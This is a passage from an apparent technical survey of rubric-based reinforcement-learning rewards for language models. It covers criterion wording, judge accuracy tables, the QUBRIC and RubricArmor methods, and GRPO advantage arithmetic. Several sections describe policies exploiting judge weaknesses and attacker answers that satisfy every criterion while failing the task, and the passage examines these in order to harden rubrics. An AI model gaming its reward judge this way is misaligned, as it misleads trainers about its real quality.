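| Mentions the capital of Canada | Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa |
| Names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics | Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier |

A judge that confuses the 2022 and 2023 winners can still apply the second version correctly by matching names. Abdoli and colleagues cite *Chasing the Tail* among the sources of their rules, so their advice partly derives from Scale AI's and is not independent support for it.

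Some knowledge can't be written into a criterion. One rubric from Abdoli and colleagues gives 4 points for authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, and a judge who doesn't know the dialect well couldn't apply it, whatever facts were added. The researchers also had five models grade answers that native speakers had already graded. All five deviated further from the native speakers on questions about culture than on questions about language, even though the rubric writers were told to include every fact a judge would need.

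### Criteria that state the standard and criteria that presuppose it

Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe self-containment as a matter of degree. A constitutive criterion states the standard, as in "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion relies on the judge's knowledge of the standard, as in "provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing". The judge then has to work out what an accurate explanation would be before checking for one.

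Even with the constitutive version, the judge must decide whether different wording meets the criterion. An answer might say that the molecules lock into an open lattice without using the term "hydrogen bonding". The QUBRIC judge is instructed to score concepts instead of exact terms, but not to fill gaps in an answer. For example, it should accept "smaller objects have proportionally more surface" as a statement about the ratio of surface area to volume. Recognizing a paraphrase takes some knowledge of the subject, though less than producing the explanation.

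A writer can state the standard only if the prompt has a reasonably definite answer. No list could cover everything that a good reply to "explain machine learning" might contain. QUBRIC therefore changes the prompts before it writes the rubrics:

1. Four strong models answer the original prompt, and a language model extracts key points from their answers.
2. A model selects one or two key points and writes a narrower question, set in a realistic scenario, to which they are the only valid core answer.
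3. A validation step checks that the key points do answer the new question and that the scenario doesn't give them away.
4. A model compares a strong model's answer with the policy's answer and turns the differences into criteria, worth 3 points for core content and 1 point for extras.
5. A filter keeps the prompts on which the starting policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

In one original prompt, the user asked how to do "machine learning trading". In the rewritten version, the user describes a trading model that is 95% accurate on historical data but loses money in live trading, explains that the training pipeline processes all the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and asks what is wrong. The criterion requires the answer to identify look-ahead bias, meaning that information from the future has leaked into the training data, and a judge who knows nothing about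 finance could apply it.

Narrowing a prompt carelessly produces criteria that are self-contained but useless. In another example, a user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. Without key points to work from, the model rewrote this as a question about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. One resulting criterion required the figure of 916 ng/dL. A judge can check this without recalling the figure or relying on opinion, but all four sample answers failed it, and the other five criteria didn't separate the answers either. With the scenario version of the prompt, ten of thirteen criteria did.

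### The measured effect on judging and training

To find out whether judges apply constitutive criteria more consistently, Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared four judges with a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, which had agreed best with people on a small sample. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Constitutive | Presupposing |
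|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Every judge agreed with the reference more on constitutive criteria than on presupposing ones, but the comparison has 5,327 constitutive cases and only 59 presupposing ones. With 59 cases, a kappa of about 0.6 has a standard error of at least 0.1, roughly the size of the average gap. The four judges' results aren't independent, because all four graded the same cases and were compared with the same reference. The two sets of criteria also concern different content. A cleaner experiment would word each requirement both ways and have the judges apply both versions to the same answers.

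Agreement between models also doesn't show that their verdicts are right. Two judges that read the same mistaken answer key will agree perfectly.

The training results are encouraging but are weaker evidence about wording. In the earlier table, rubrics for the original prompts lowered the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.0 to 68.6, while rubrics for the rewritten prompts raised it to 76.5. On three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, none of which resembled the training data, the average rose from 56.4 to 58.1 with the original prompts and to 62.7 with the rewritten ones. The gain on open-ended tests is reassuring because training only on questions with definite answers could have caused the same problem as a countable substitute.

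These gains come from the whole pipeline. When the researchers removed the final filter, the score on hard prompts fell by 6.8 points, more than QUBRIC's gain over the starting model. Writing criteria from the strong model's answer without comparing it with the policy's lowered the score by 5.4 points. No experiment kept the prompts the same while changing the criteria from constitutive to presupposing.

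If the criteria contain the answers, a small model should be an adequate judge. In a more direct test of this, Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with three judges. They scored the results with a newer evaluator, so the figures are not comparable with those above. The starting model scored 68.6 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. Training raised this to 71.9 with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 71.2 with the much larger Qwen3-235B and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits their explanation, but nobody repeated the comparison with presupposing criteria, so the small judge might have been good enough with those too.

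### Giving the judge a source to read

An answer key lets the judge check whether an answer contains a particular fact, but not whether the rest of the answer is true. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a shopping assistant. Compared with training on programmatic checks alone, training with criteria written for each request made its answers more helpful, but raised the rate of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such side effects lowered the rate to 7.7%. One of the general criteria forbids recommending products that do not exist, but the judge needs another source of information to know which products do.

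*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, Los Alamos National Laboratory, May 2026) builds that source into the training. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, turned roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. Each criterion comes with required elements, expected keywords, a scoring guide and a verification method.

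During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the question, so it can't copy from the source passage. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the question, the answer, the rubric and up to 50,000 characters of the passage. The researchers compare it to an examiner with an answer key. It can award any fraction of a criterion's points, whereas most judges described so far give only a yes or no.

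The trained model earned 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions, compared with 26.1% for the starting model and 41.8% for a version that learned by imitating answers from the same documents. They also tested the starting and trained models on four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
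| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (its hardest questions) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The largest gains are in science, which fits the training material. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting model did no better than guessing, while the trained model answered about a third correctly. On GPQA Diamond, the trained model answered 16 more of the 198 questions correctly.

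All these results come from one training run. The same model served as judge in training and in the held-out test, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not have people or another judge check the results independently. They acknowledge that the policy may have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses. The outside benchmarks avoid this problem because they score final answers against a key, but the gains on them are much smaller than the gain on held-out rubrics.

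The experiment also doesn't show that reading the passage helped, because the researchers never trained a version whose judge saw only the rubric. The method still relies partly on self-contained criteria, since the model that wrote the rubrics had instructions to make them understandable without the passage. The judge therefore had both an answer key and the passage to check it against.

Bhattarai and colleagues say that the passage lets the reward penalize unsupported claims, but the rubrics they define have no negative weights, and the judge awards points only for the listed criteria. A false statement can therefore lower the score only if it affects one of those criteria. If an answer meets every criterion but also includes an invented measurement, the judge may notice that the measurement contradicts the passage but has no criterion for deducting points.

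### When the answer key is wrong

When a criterion includes the answer, the judge doesn't have to recall it, but the writer may get it wrong. If the criterion leaves the answer out, the judge might know better than the writer. Once a wrong answer is written into the criterion, the judge will reward that mistake, and a more reliable judge will do so more consistently.

A criterion can meet every formal requirement and still reward an error. For example, Rezaei and colleagues count as a merit the false remark that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Suppose a criterion awards 3 points for this remark, and four answers otherwise score 10 points each. If two of them include the remark, the scores are 13, 13, 10 and 10, with a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The two answers with the remark get an advantage of +1, and the two correct ones get −1. A weight of 1 point would produce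 the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When answers are otherwise equal, even a minor criterion that rewards an error determines the whole update.

Neither of the two pipelines that write keys automatically has a strong defense against this. Bhattarai and colleagues check only the structure of their rubrics, such as whether every field is present and there are enough criteria. They acknowledge that the rubrics can inherit biases from the documents and from the model that wrote them. QUBRIC checks that the key points answer the rewritten question, but it relies on a language model to do so. It also prioritizes prompts on which the strong models' answers disagree. The answers may disagree because the prompt is open-ended, which is the problem QUBRIC sets out to fix, or because some of them are wrong.

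### When the answer key is too narrow

A correct key can still exclude other correct answers. Barium hydroxide solution also turns milky with carbon dioxide, because barium carbonate is insoluble. An answer that recommends it would score 0 on the carbon dioxide rubric, the same as an answer that ignores the question.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues found the same fault in rubrics for computer code. One prompt asked for a form for editing user profiles, built with the web framework Angular. One criterion was carelessly narrowed to require that the code set up the form in a function called ngOnInit. All four sample answers failed it because they used a different, equally valid approach.

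No answer passes this criterion, so checking it takes time and teaches the policy nothing. A narrow criterion does more harm when some answers meet it. QUBRIC's version of the same prompt includes a criterion requiring Angular's "signals", one way of tracking changes to data, and one of the four sample answers met it. The researchers count such criteria as successes because they separate the answers, but forms in Angular work without signals. The paper prints only the beginning of the rewritten prompt, which may ask for signals explicitly. If it doesn't, this criterion trains the policy to follow a coding preference.

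Narrow keys may also help explain why the rubrics for the original prompts did so badly. Two-thirds of their criteria checked for a specific fact, compared with 38% for the rewritten prompts. An open-ended prompt has many good answers, and a rubric full of specific facts describes only one of them. During training, the policy's answers to the original prompts grew from about 14,000 characters to 22,000, while its reward on held-out prompts declined. Zhang, Feng and colleagues think the policy memorized answers particular to the training prompts.

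A writer can make a criterion about testing for carbon dioxide accept more answers by listing alternatives, as in "uses limewater or barium hydroxide solution". The criterion is still self-contained, but it rejects an answer that recommends an infrared sensor. "Uses a valid test, such as limewater" accepts the sensor only if the judge knows that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light. A reference passage on ways to detect the gas would let the judge look that up.

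## Writing criteria and testing them against a judge

A criterion that looks clear to its writer can still lead the judge to wrong verdicts. Writers can check for this before training by comparing the judge's verdicts with their own.

### From prompt to rubric

Mehta and colleagues build each training example in three stages. A domain expert writes the prompt and a reference answer, an expert writes the rubric using that answer as a guide, and a second expert independently reviews the work. If the experts disagree, a senior reviewer decides. Each finished rubric has 10 to 40 criteria.

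*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for rubric-based judging. Its annotators write 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, without seeing any answers, so they can't tailor the criteria to an answer they already like. Two annotators work separately, and a senior reviewer combines their lists, keeping only the criteria both support and removing overlaps.

Hiding the answers from rubric writers makes sense for a benchmark that has to compare answers fairly. For training, writers also need to know which mistakes models make, and they can rarely tell from the prompt alone. Shen and colleagues found that model-written rubrics picked the better answer far more often when the model writing them had seen sample answers, though this may not be true of human writers.

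Outlier, a platform where people write and grade AI training data, suggests a quick test for a draft criterion: two graders working separately should reach the same score. The test comes from its guide *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, which advertises a course made with Scale AI. The guide's first example might fail this test. It requires an answer about inflation to identify "at least three contributing factors", and graders could easily disagree about whether supply shortages and higher shipping costs are one factor or two. Listing the acceptable factors would settle most such disagreements.

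### Checking how the judge reads a criterion

Mehta and colleagues put every criterion through a calibration loop with a judge model:

1. The writer grades a reference answer on the criterion by hand.
2. The judge grades the same answer.
3. If the verdicts differ, the writer looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises it.
4. The writer edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

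One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration". The judge failed a poem for the phrase "his heart" because both words begin with "h". Most readers wouldn't call that alliteration, since "his" is normally unstressed. The writer changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the poem.

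The fourth step matters because a reference answer is usually good, so a judge that passed everything would agree with the writer on nearly every positive criterion. Only a damaged answer would expose it. To test the criterion "The answer says that the limewater turns milky," the writer could change "milky" to "red" in the reference answer. If the judge still passes the answer, it may be responding to the word "limewater" and ignoring the result.

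Checking a judge's grades on two answers can reveal a criterion it consistently misreads, but often misses one it misreads only occasionally. If a judge is wrong about a criterion on 30% of answers and its errors are independent, it has a 49% chance (0.7²) of grading both answers correctly. With ten varied answers, the chance of grading them all correctly falls to about 3%. Grading ten answers by hand for every criterion would be a lot of work for a long rubric, so a writer might do it only for the criteria with the largest weights.

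*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether agreement between several judges could replace the hand grades with less work. It used five judges and several versions of each rubric, on material that included medical answers graded by physicians. Clarifying the rubrics without human grades made the judges agree more with one another, but not with people. For example, five judges might all read a vague criterion about the limewater test as "mentions limewater", and rewriting the criterion that way would make them agree perfectly on the wrong standard.

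### Attacking a rubric before training

The calibration loop tests the criteria that a writer has thought of. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for what the rubric lets through. In their method, RubricArmor, language models repeat the following steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
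2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect. Each criterion must be atomic and self-contained and must not overlap with the others.
5. The revision stands only if the attacking answer now loses points and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria have survived.

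The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. In another example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition contains, so an answer with a wrong definition passes. The repaired criterion includes the correct definition.

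Yang and colleagues measured how often the better of two answers gets the higher rubric score, with ties counting as half. These are the averages over nine sets of pairs, in percent:

| How the rubrics were made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1 |
| Repaired after the attacker described defects without writing an answer | 71.7 |
| Repaired using compliant answers with no deliberate defects | 72.8 |
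| Refined by the method of *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1 |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric helped little. On one of the nine sets, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because the model revised the rubric to catch defects that no real answer had, which penalized good answers. The full method improved accuracy without making rubrics much longer. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

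The gain depends heavily on which model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, RubricArmor added 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote the rubrics for the table above, but only 0.9 with the stronger GLM-5.1. The writer also mattered more than the judge. For rubrics written from the prompt alone, switching the writer from Gemini to GLM-5.1 raised accuracy from 62.1% to 85.4%. Keeping Gemini's rubrics and switching the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to GLM-5.1 raised it only to 71.5%. JudgeBench pairs differ in objective correctness, so a strong writer can solve the problem and put the solution in the rubric. The gap might be smaller for open-ended prompts.

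In training, RubricArmor's rubrics led in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small Qwen models, but on length-controlled AlpacaEval they beat the best competing method by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

The method's main weakness is that the same language model serves as the attacker, the quality judge and the repair model. If that model has wrongly learned that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, it won't flag an answer that says so when it acts as the quality judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

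### What model writers miss

RubricBench measures how far model-written rubrics fall short of human ones. It has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference data, covering chat, code, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs that are easy to misjudge. In many, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. A judge swayed by such features can therefore do worse than chance. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer only 40.2% of the time.

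The same judges reached about 58% accuracy with rubrics they had written themselves, and human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. Extra computation also helped much more with human rubrics than with model-written ones. Since the judges were the same in both cases, the gap comes from the criteria.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to requirements that a prompt implies without stating. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest stops and accessible routes even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Models turn explicit instructions into criteria well but often miss these implied requirements. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar shortfall in medicine, where model-written rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria that physicians include. Showing the model human rubrics for similar prompts made its rubrics more like the human-written ones.

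The 27-point gap applies to pairs chosen to be difficult. Human rubrics had a much smaller advantage in the training runs of Rezaei and colleagues, where the prompts were not selected for difficulty.

### Auditing a human-written rubric

Rubrics written by people also break the principles. The glyoxal rubric that Rezaei and colleagues print has twenty criteria, with 51 positive points and 35 penalty points.

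Some of the rubric's criteria are not mutually exclusive. It gives 5 points for a valid step that forms the ring and subtracts 8 for one particular mistake in forming it. A plan with that mistake scores 13 points below a correct one, or 0.25 of the score, while a plan that leaves the step out loses only 5. The writer may have intended to punish a false step more than a missing one. A less defensible overlap is that three criteria, worth 12 points in total, give the same named reaction as an example, so a plan could use it once and earn points for all three.

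**Collectively exhaustive.** The criteria cover everything the prompt requests (a route, its cost and its hazards), but they don't penalize false safety information. A plan that describes a dangerous step as harmless can lose at most the 5 points for identifying hazards, and it loses none if the judge overlooks the error. The rubric also doesn't mention purifying the product, though one of the criteria OnlineRubrics later added does.

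An **atomic** criterion tests a single requirement. One criterion that isn't atomic requires a plan to state the hazards of each step. Because the judge scores each criterion all or nothing, a plan that covers four of its five steps gets 0 points, the same as a plan that covers none. This criterion is hard to split because different plans have different steps. "A clear format with bolded section titles" is easier to split into two criteria, one for clarity and one for bold titles.

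These criteria may not be objective, because graders could disagree about what counts as a clear format, an expensive chemical or a "major" step. A plan earns 3 points for having fewer than five major steps, so its score depends on which steps the grader considers major.

Four criteria, worth 20 points, are not self-contained. They require a "valid" step, but a judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether a step is valid. The "such as" examples help only when a plan uses one of them, and even then the judge has to decide whether the plan uses it correctly. The largest penalty, for impossible structures, has the same problem.

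The remaining 31 points do not depend on a valid step. They reward features such as the right starting material, hazard advice, a clear format and a discussion of yields. A plan with no working chemistry could score 31/51, or 0.61, if it avoids the listed mistakes and the judge accepts its claim to make the right product. An attacker like the one in RubricArmor would probably find such a plan quickly. Capping the score of any plan without a valid route would close this gap, but only if the judge can tell whether a route is valid.

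### How often judges are right

To choose a judge, Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on whether answers met the criteria in their own rubrics, using 500 prompts in each domain and two to six answers per prompt. They compared several models by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen satisfied criterion higher than an unsatisfied one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

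The models averaged an AUC of 0.811 on everyday prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. If the AUC was calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria, it equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the judge passes satisfied criteria and how often it fails unsatisfied ones. An AUC of 0.768 would then mean that the judge's error rates on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria average 23%.

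Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini as the judge because it balanced accuracy with cost. Cost matters because three passes over the expert training set, with sixteen answers per prompt, produce about 89,000 answers and 1.6 million verdicts.

The best judges of 2026 do much better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labeled verdicts. Some concern research reports of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and others concern records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,000. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in percent:

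| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models match human annotators on research reports and come close on coding records. The two GPT-OSS models trail the annotators by much more on coding records than on research reports. In one case, a criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to give out a password, but quoted the hidden rule that forbade it. The judge passed it for keeping the password secret, though the criterion didn't test that.

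These figures describe well-made criteria, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria before the test if they were subjective, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. About 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or impossible to verify. A rubric like the one for glyoxal would probably be harder to judge, but Peng and colleagues did not measure how the judges handled the removed criteria.

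Smaller checks give similar results. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 criteria. The same model did far worse on Peng and colleagues' coding records, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behavior in AI systems, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement among people.

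A judge with a high overall agreement rate can still be more prone to one kind of error than the other. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, reports that its judge was right on 86% of criteria, with 79 verdicts too lenient and 69 too strict. The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the judge passed between a fifth and a quarter of the unsatisfied criteria but failed only about a tenth of the satisfied ones. The error counts are similar because the agents satisfied far more criteria than they failed.

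Asking the same judge again corrects only its random mistakes. In tests for *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini graded the same answers eight times, and the runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria. If the disagreements were random departures from a stable verdict, each run would depart from it only about 1.4% of the time. Any other errors would be repeated in every run. This may be why Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improved accuracy, but by less with each added vote.

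Judges may also be least reliable on the best answers. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports from three systems. Agreement between the two judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Kappa tends to fall when almost every verdict is the same, which may explain part of the drop. If the rest of the drop is real, judges agree least on the strong answers that Zhang and colleagues consider most important to rank correctly.

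### One criterion at a time or all at once

Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade all the criteria for an answer in a single call. Grading each criterion separately would have raised the number of calls for the expert training set from about 89,000 to 1.6 million, and each call would have included the prompt and the answer again.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that grading criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made repeated verdicts less consistent in seven of eight. The smaller of its two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more lenient, especially toward criteria in the first half of the list. The larger, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Peng and colleagues also found that batching reduces both cost and accuracy.

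*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate judgment for each criterion in its main runs to avoid halo effects. Psychologists have known since 1920 that a rater impressed by one quality of a person tends to give higher marks for unrelated ones. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once could do the same, passing a doubtful criterion because the answer did well on the others. These correlated errors would harm the rubric score more than the same number of uncorrelated ones.

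### What judge errors do to the score

Suppose every verdict has the same probability $e$ of being wrong. If the correct verdict is $v$, either 0 or 1, the judge's verdict averages

$$(1-e)\,v + e\,(1-v) = e + (1-2e)\,v$$

If a judge misgrades each criterion with probability $e$, whether or not the answer meets it, a true score of $S$ on a rubric of equally weighted positive criteria becomes $e + (1-2e)S$ on average. The average difference between two answers' scores is therefore multiplied by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.1$, answers that satisfy eight and five of ten criteria average 0.74 and 0.50, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24.

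When a judge's lenient and strict errors have different rates, $a$ and $b$, the factor is $1-a-b$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.79 for GPT-5.4 on coding records, and would be only 0.54 for the average judge on Rezaei and colleagues' expert prompts if their AUC is a balanced accuracy.

GRPO's rescaling would undo a uniform shrinkage, but not the random variation around the average. Each verdict has a variance of $e(1-e)$, so the score on $n$ equal criteria has a standard deviation of

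$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. With $e = 0.1$ and ten criteria, this is 0.095 if the errors are independent and 0.22 if their correlation is 0.5.

These errors can put two answers in the wrong order. The table gives the approximate probability, using a normal approximation, counting ties as half and assuming that errors on one answer are independent of errors on the other:

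| True difference | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion out of ten | 28% | 40% |
| Three criteria out of ten | 4% | 22% |

Judge errors that affect every answer in a group equally cancel out in GRPO, but errors that favor some answers over others harm training. A policy can also learn to produce answers that trigger these errors.

Unequal weights make the score noisier. With $e = 0.1$ and independent errors, the score on the glyoxal rubric has a standard deviation of 0.126, almost twice the 0.067 that twenty equal positive criteria would give. The six penalties account for more than half of the variance because each criterion contributes in proportion to the square of its weight. A writer with time to calibrate only a few criteria should therefore start with the largest penalties.

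Error rates also differ between criteria, which changes their effective weights. Suppose the judge is wrong 30% of the time about whether the ring-forming step is valid, but only 2% of the time about the bold-title format. On the 5-point chemistry criterion, answers with a valid step then score an average of 2.0 points (5 × 0.4) more than answers without one. On the 3-point format criterion, the average difference is 2.9 points (3 × 0.96), so the training signal is stronger for bold titles than for a valid ring-forming step.

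## From verdicts to a dense reward

A reward can be dense because it has many possible levels or because it is given at several points in a long task. A rubric score has many levels automatically. Rewarding separate steps requires an additional mechanism, since the judge normally reads an answer only once, at the end.

### Many levels of score for one answer

Suppose four answers to the same prompt satisfy 0, 1, 2 and 2 of three equally weighted criteria. The training program can reward only complete success, or it can reward the fraction of criteria satisfied:

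| Criteria satisfied | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fraction satisfied | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.51 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.90 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.90 |

All-or-nothing scoring gives all four answers the same score, so the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Partial credit separates the answers, so training can move the policy toward the better ones.

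Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give a formula for how often a pass-or-fail reward wastes a group. If each of $G$ answers passes independently with probability $p$, the probability that all of them get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each answer has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 43%. Sampling sixteen answers lowers this to 19% but doubles the compute needed to generate and judge them.

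Longer rubrics make all-or-nothing scoring worse. A policy that satisfies each of twenty criteria 80% of the time, independently, satisfies all twenty in only about 1% of its answers. In 83% of groups of sixteen answers, none would pass.

### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it ignores how large the differences between scores are. Suppose four equally good answers each satisfy 27 of 30 criteria, for a score of 0.90, but the judge wrongly passes one of them on a 28th, raising its score to 0.933. That answer's advantage is 1.73, higher than any in the previous table, and the other three get −0.58. A wrong verdict on one of thirty criteria produces a larger advantage than the real difference between satisfying none of the criteria and satisfying two-thirds of them.

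If one answer in a group of $G$ answers scores higher than the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 in a group of sixteen. A small scoring error can therefore produce the same advantage as a large one. This is a particular problem late in training, when most answers are good and many of the remaining differences may be mistakes by the judge.

For this reason, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) don't divide by the standard deviation in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They subtract the group's mean and multiply the result by a constant, 6. The lucky answer's advantage is then only 0.15, while the answers that satisfied 0, 1, 2 and 2 of three criteria get −2.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

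The drawback is that a real difference between two excellent answers also has little effect, and Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that those differences matter most. But without the division, a difference on a 10-point criterion has ten times the effect of a difference on a 1-point criterion, even when the answers in a group differ on only that criterion.

### How difficult a criterion should be

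A criterion can separate two answers only if one satisfies it and the other doesn't. If each of the policy's answers satisfies it with probability $p$, the criterion separates a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of all pairs, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. The variance of the verdict, $p(1-p)$, is also highest at $p = 0.5$.

If the criteria are independent, each one contributes $w^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total points, where $w$ is its weight and $p$ is the probability that the policy passes it. A 10-point criterion that the policy passes 99% of the time therefore contributes about as much as a 2-point criterion that it passes half the time, even though the first may matter far more to the user.

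This explains the rule of thumb in *Chasing the Tail* that a model should fail about half of the criteria. The rule isn't sufficient, because if every answer passes the same ten criteria and fails the other ten, the model fails exactly half but every answer gets the same score. The useful quantity is each criterion's pass rate over several answers from the current policy.

Mehta and colleagues test frontier models on each prompt while writing it and its rubric, and revise the prompt if it is too easy or too hard. A small model might fail completely on a prompt that challenges a frontier model, but partial credit reduces this risk. Their small policy satisfied a little over half of the criteria before training, which is close to the ideal on average.

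Difficulty shouldn't be the only reason to keep or drop a criterion. A penalty for a dangerous dose might apply to one answer in a hundred, so it does nothing in most groups, but where it does apply, it may be the most important criterion in the rubric. A difficult criterion is only worth having if passing it makes an answer better.

### Combining the verdicts

With the usual weighted sum, a response can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting minor ones, even if a developer adjusts the weights for correlated criteria. Other ways of combining verdicts are meant to prevent this.

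Mehta and colleagues divide the criteria into three groups, required, bonus and penalty, and average each group separately:

$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1 - s_c)$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise, and a penalty criterion describes something the answer should avoid. The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which set the influence of the bonuses and penalties. Mehta and colleagues say that under this structure a bonus can only raise the reward and an error can only lower it, so missing a bonus or avoiding an error leaves the reward unchanged.

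That distinction disappears in GRPO, which only compares answers to each other. If some answers earn a bonus, the others fall below the average, just as they would if the criterion were required. The formula is a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight depends on which group of criteria it belongs to and how many criteria that group contains. For example, adding a second penalty criterion halves the deduction for violating the first.

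In the carbon dioxide rubric, suppose the two limewater criteria are required, the calcium carbonate criterion is a bonus with $\alpha = 0.2$, and the splint error is a penalty with $\beta = 0.5$. The effective weights are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5. These are proportional to the original weights of 5, 5, 2 and −4, except that the penalty is slightly larger.

A hard gate works differently. It sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so no number of minor merits can compensate. The table compares the advantages of the four answers from the first section under the weighted sum, under the three groups, and under a gate that requires both limewater criteria:

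| What the answer contains | Weighted sum | Required, bonus and penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limewater, turning milky | +0.98 | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Limewater, turning milky, calcium carbonate, and the splint error | +0.61 | +0.49 | +0.77 |
| Limewater only | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| The splint error only | −1.63 | −1.64 | −0.99 |

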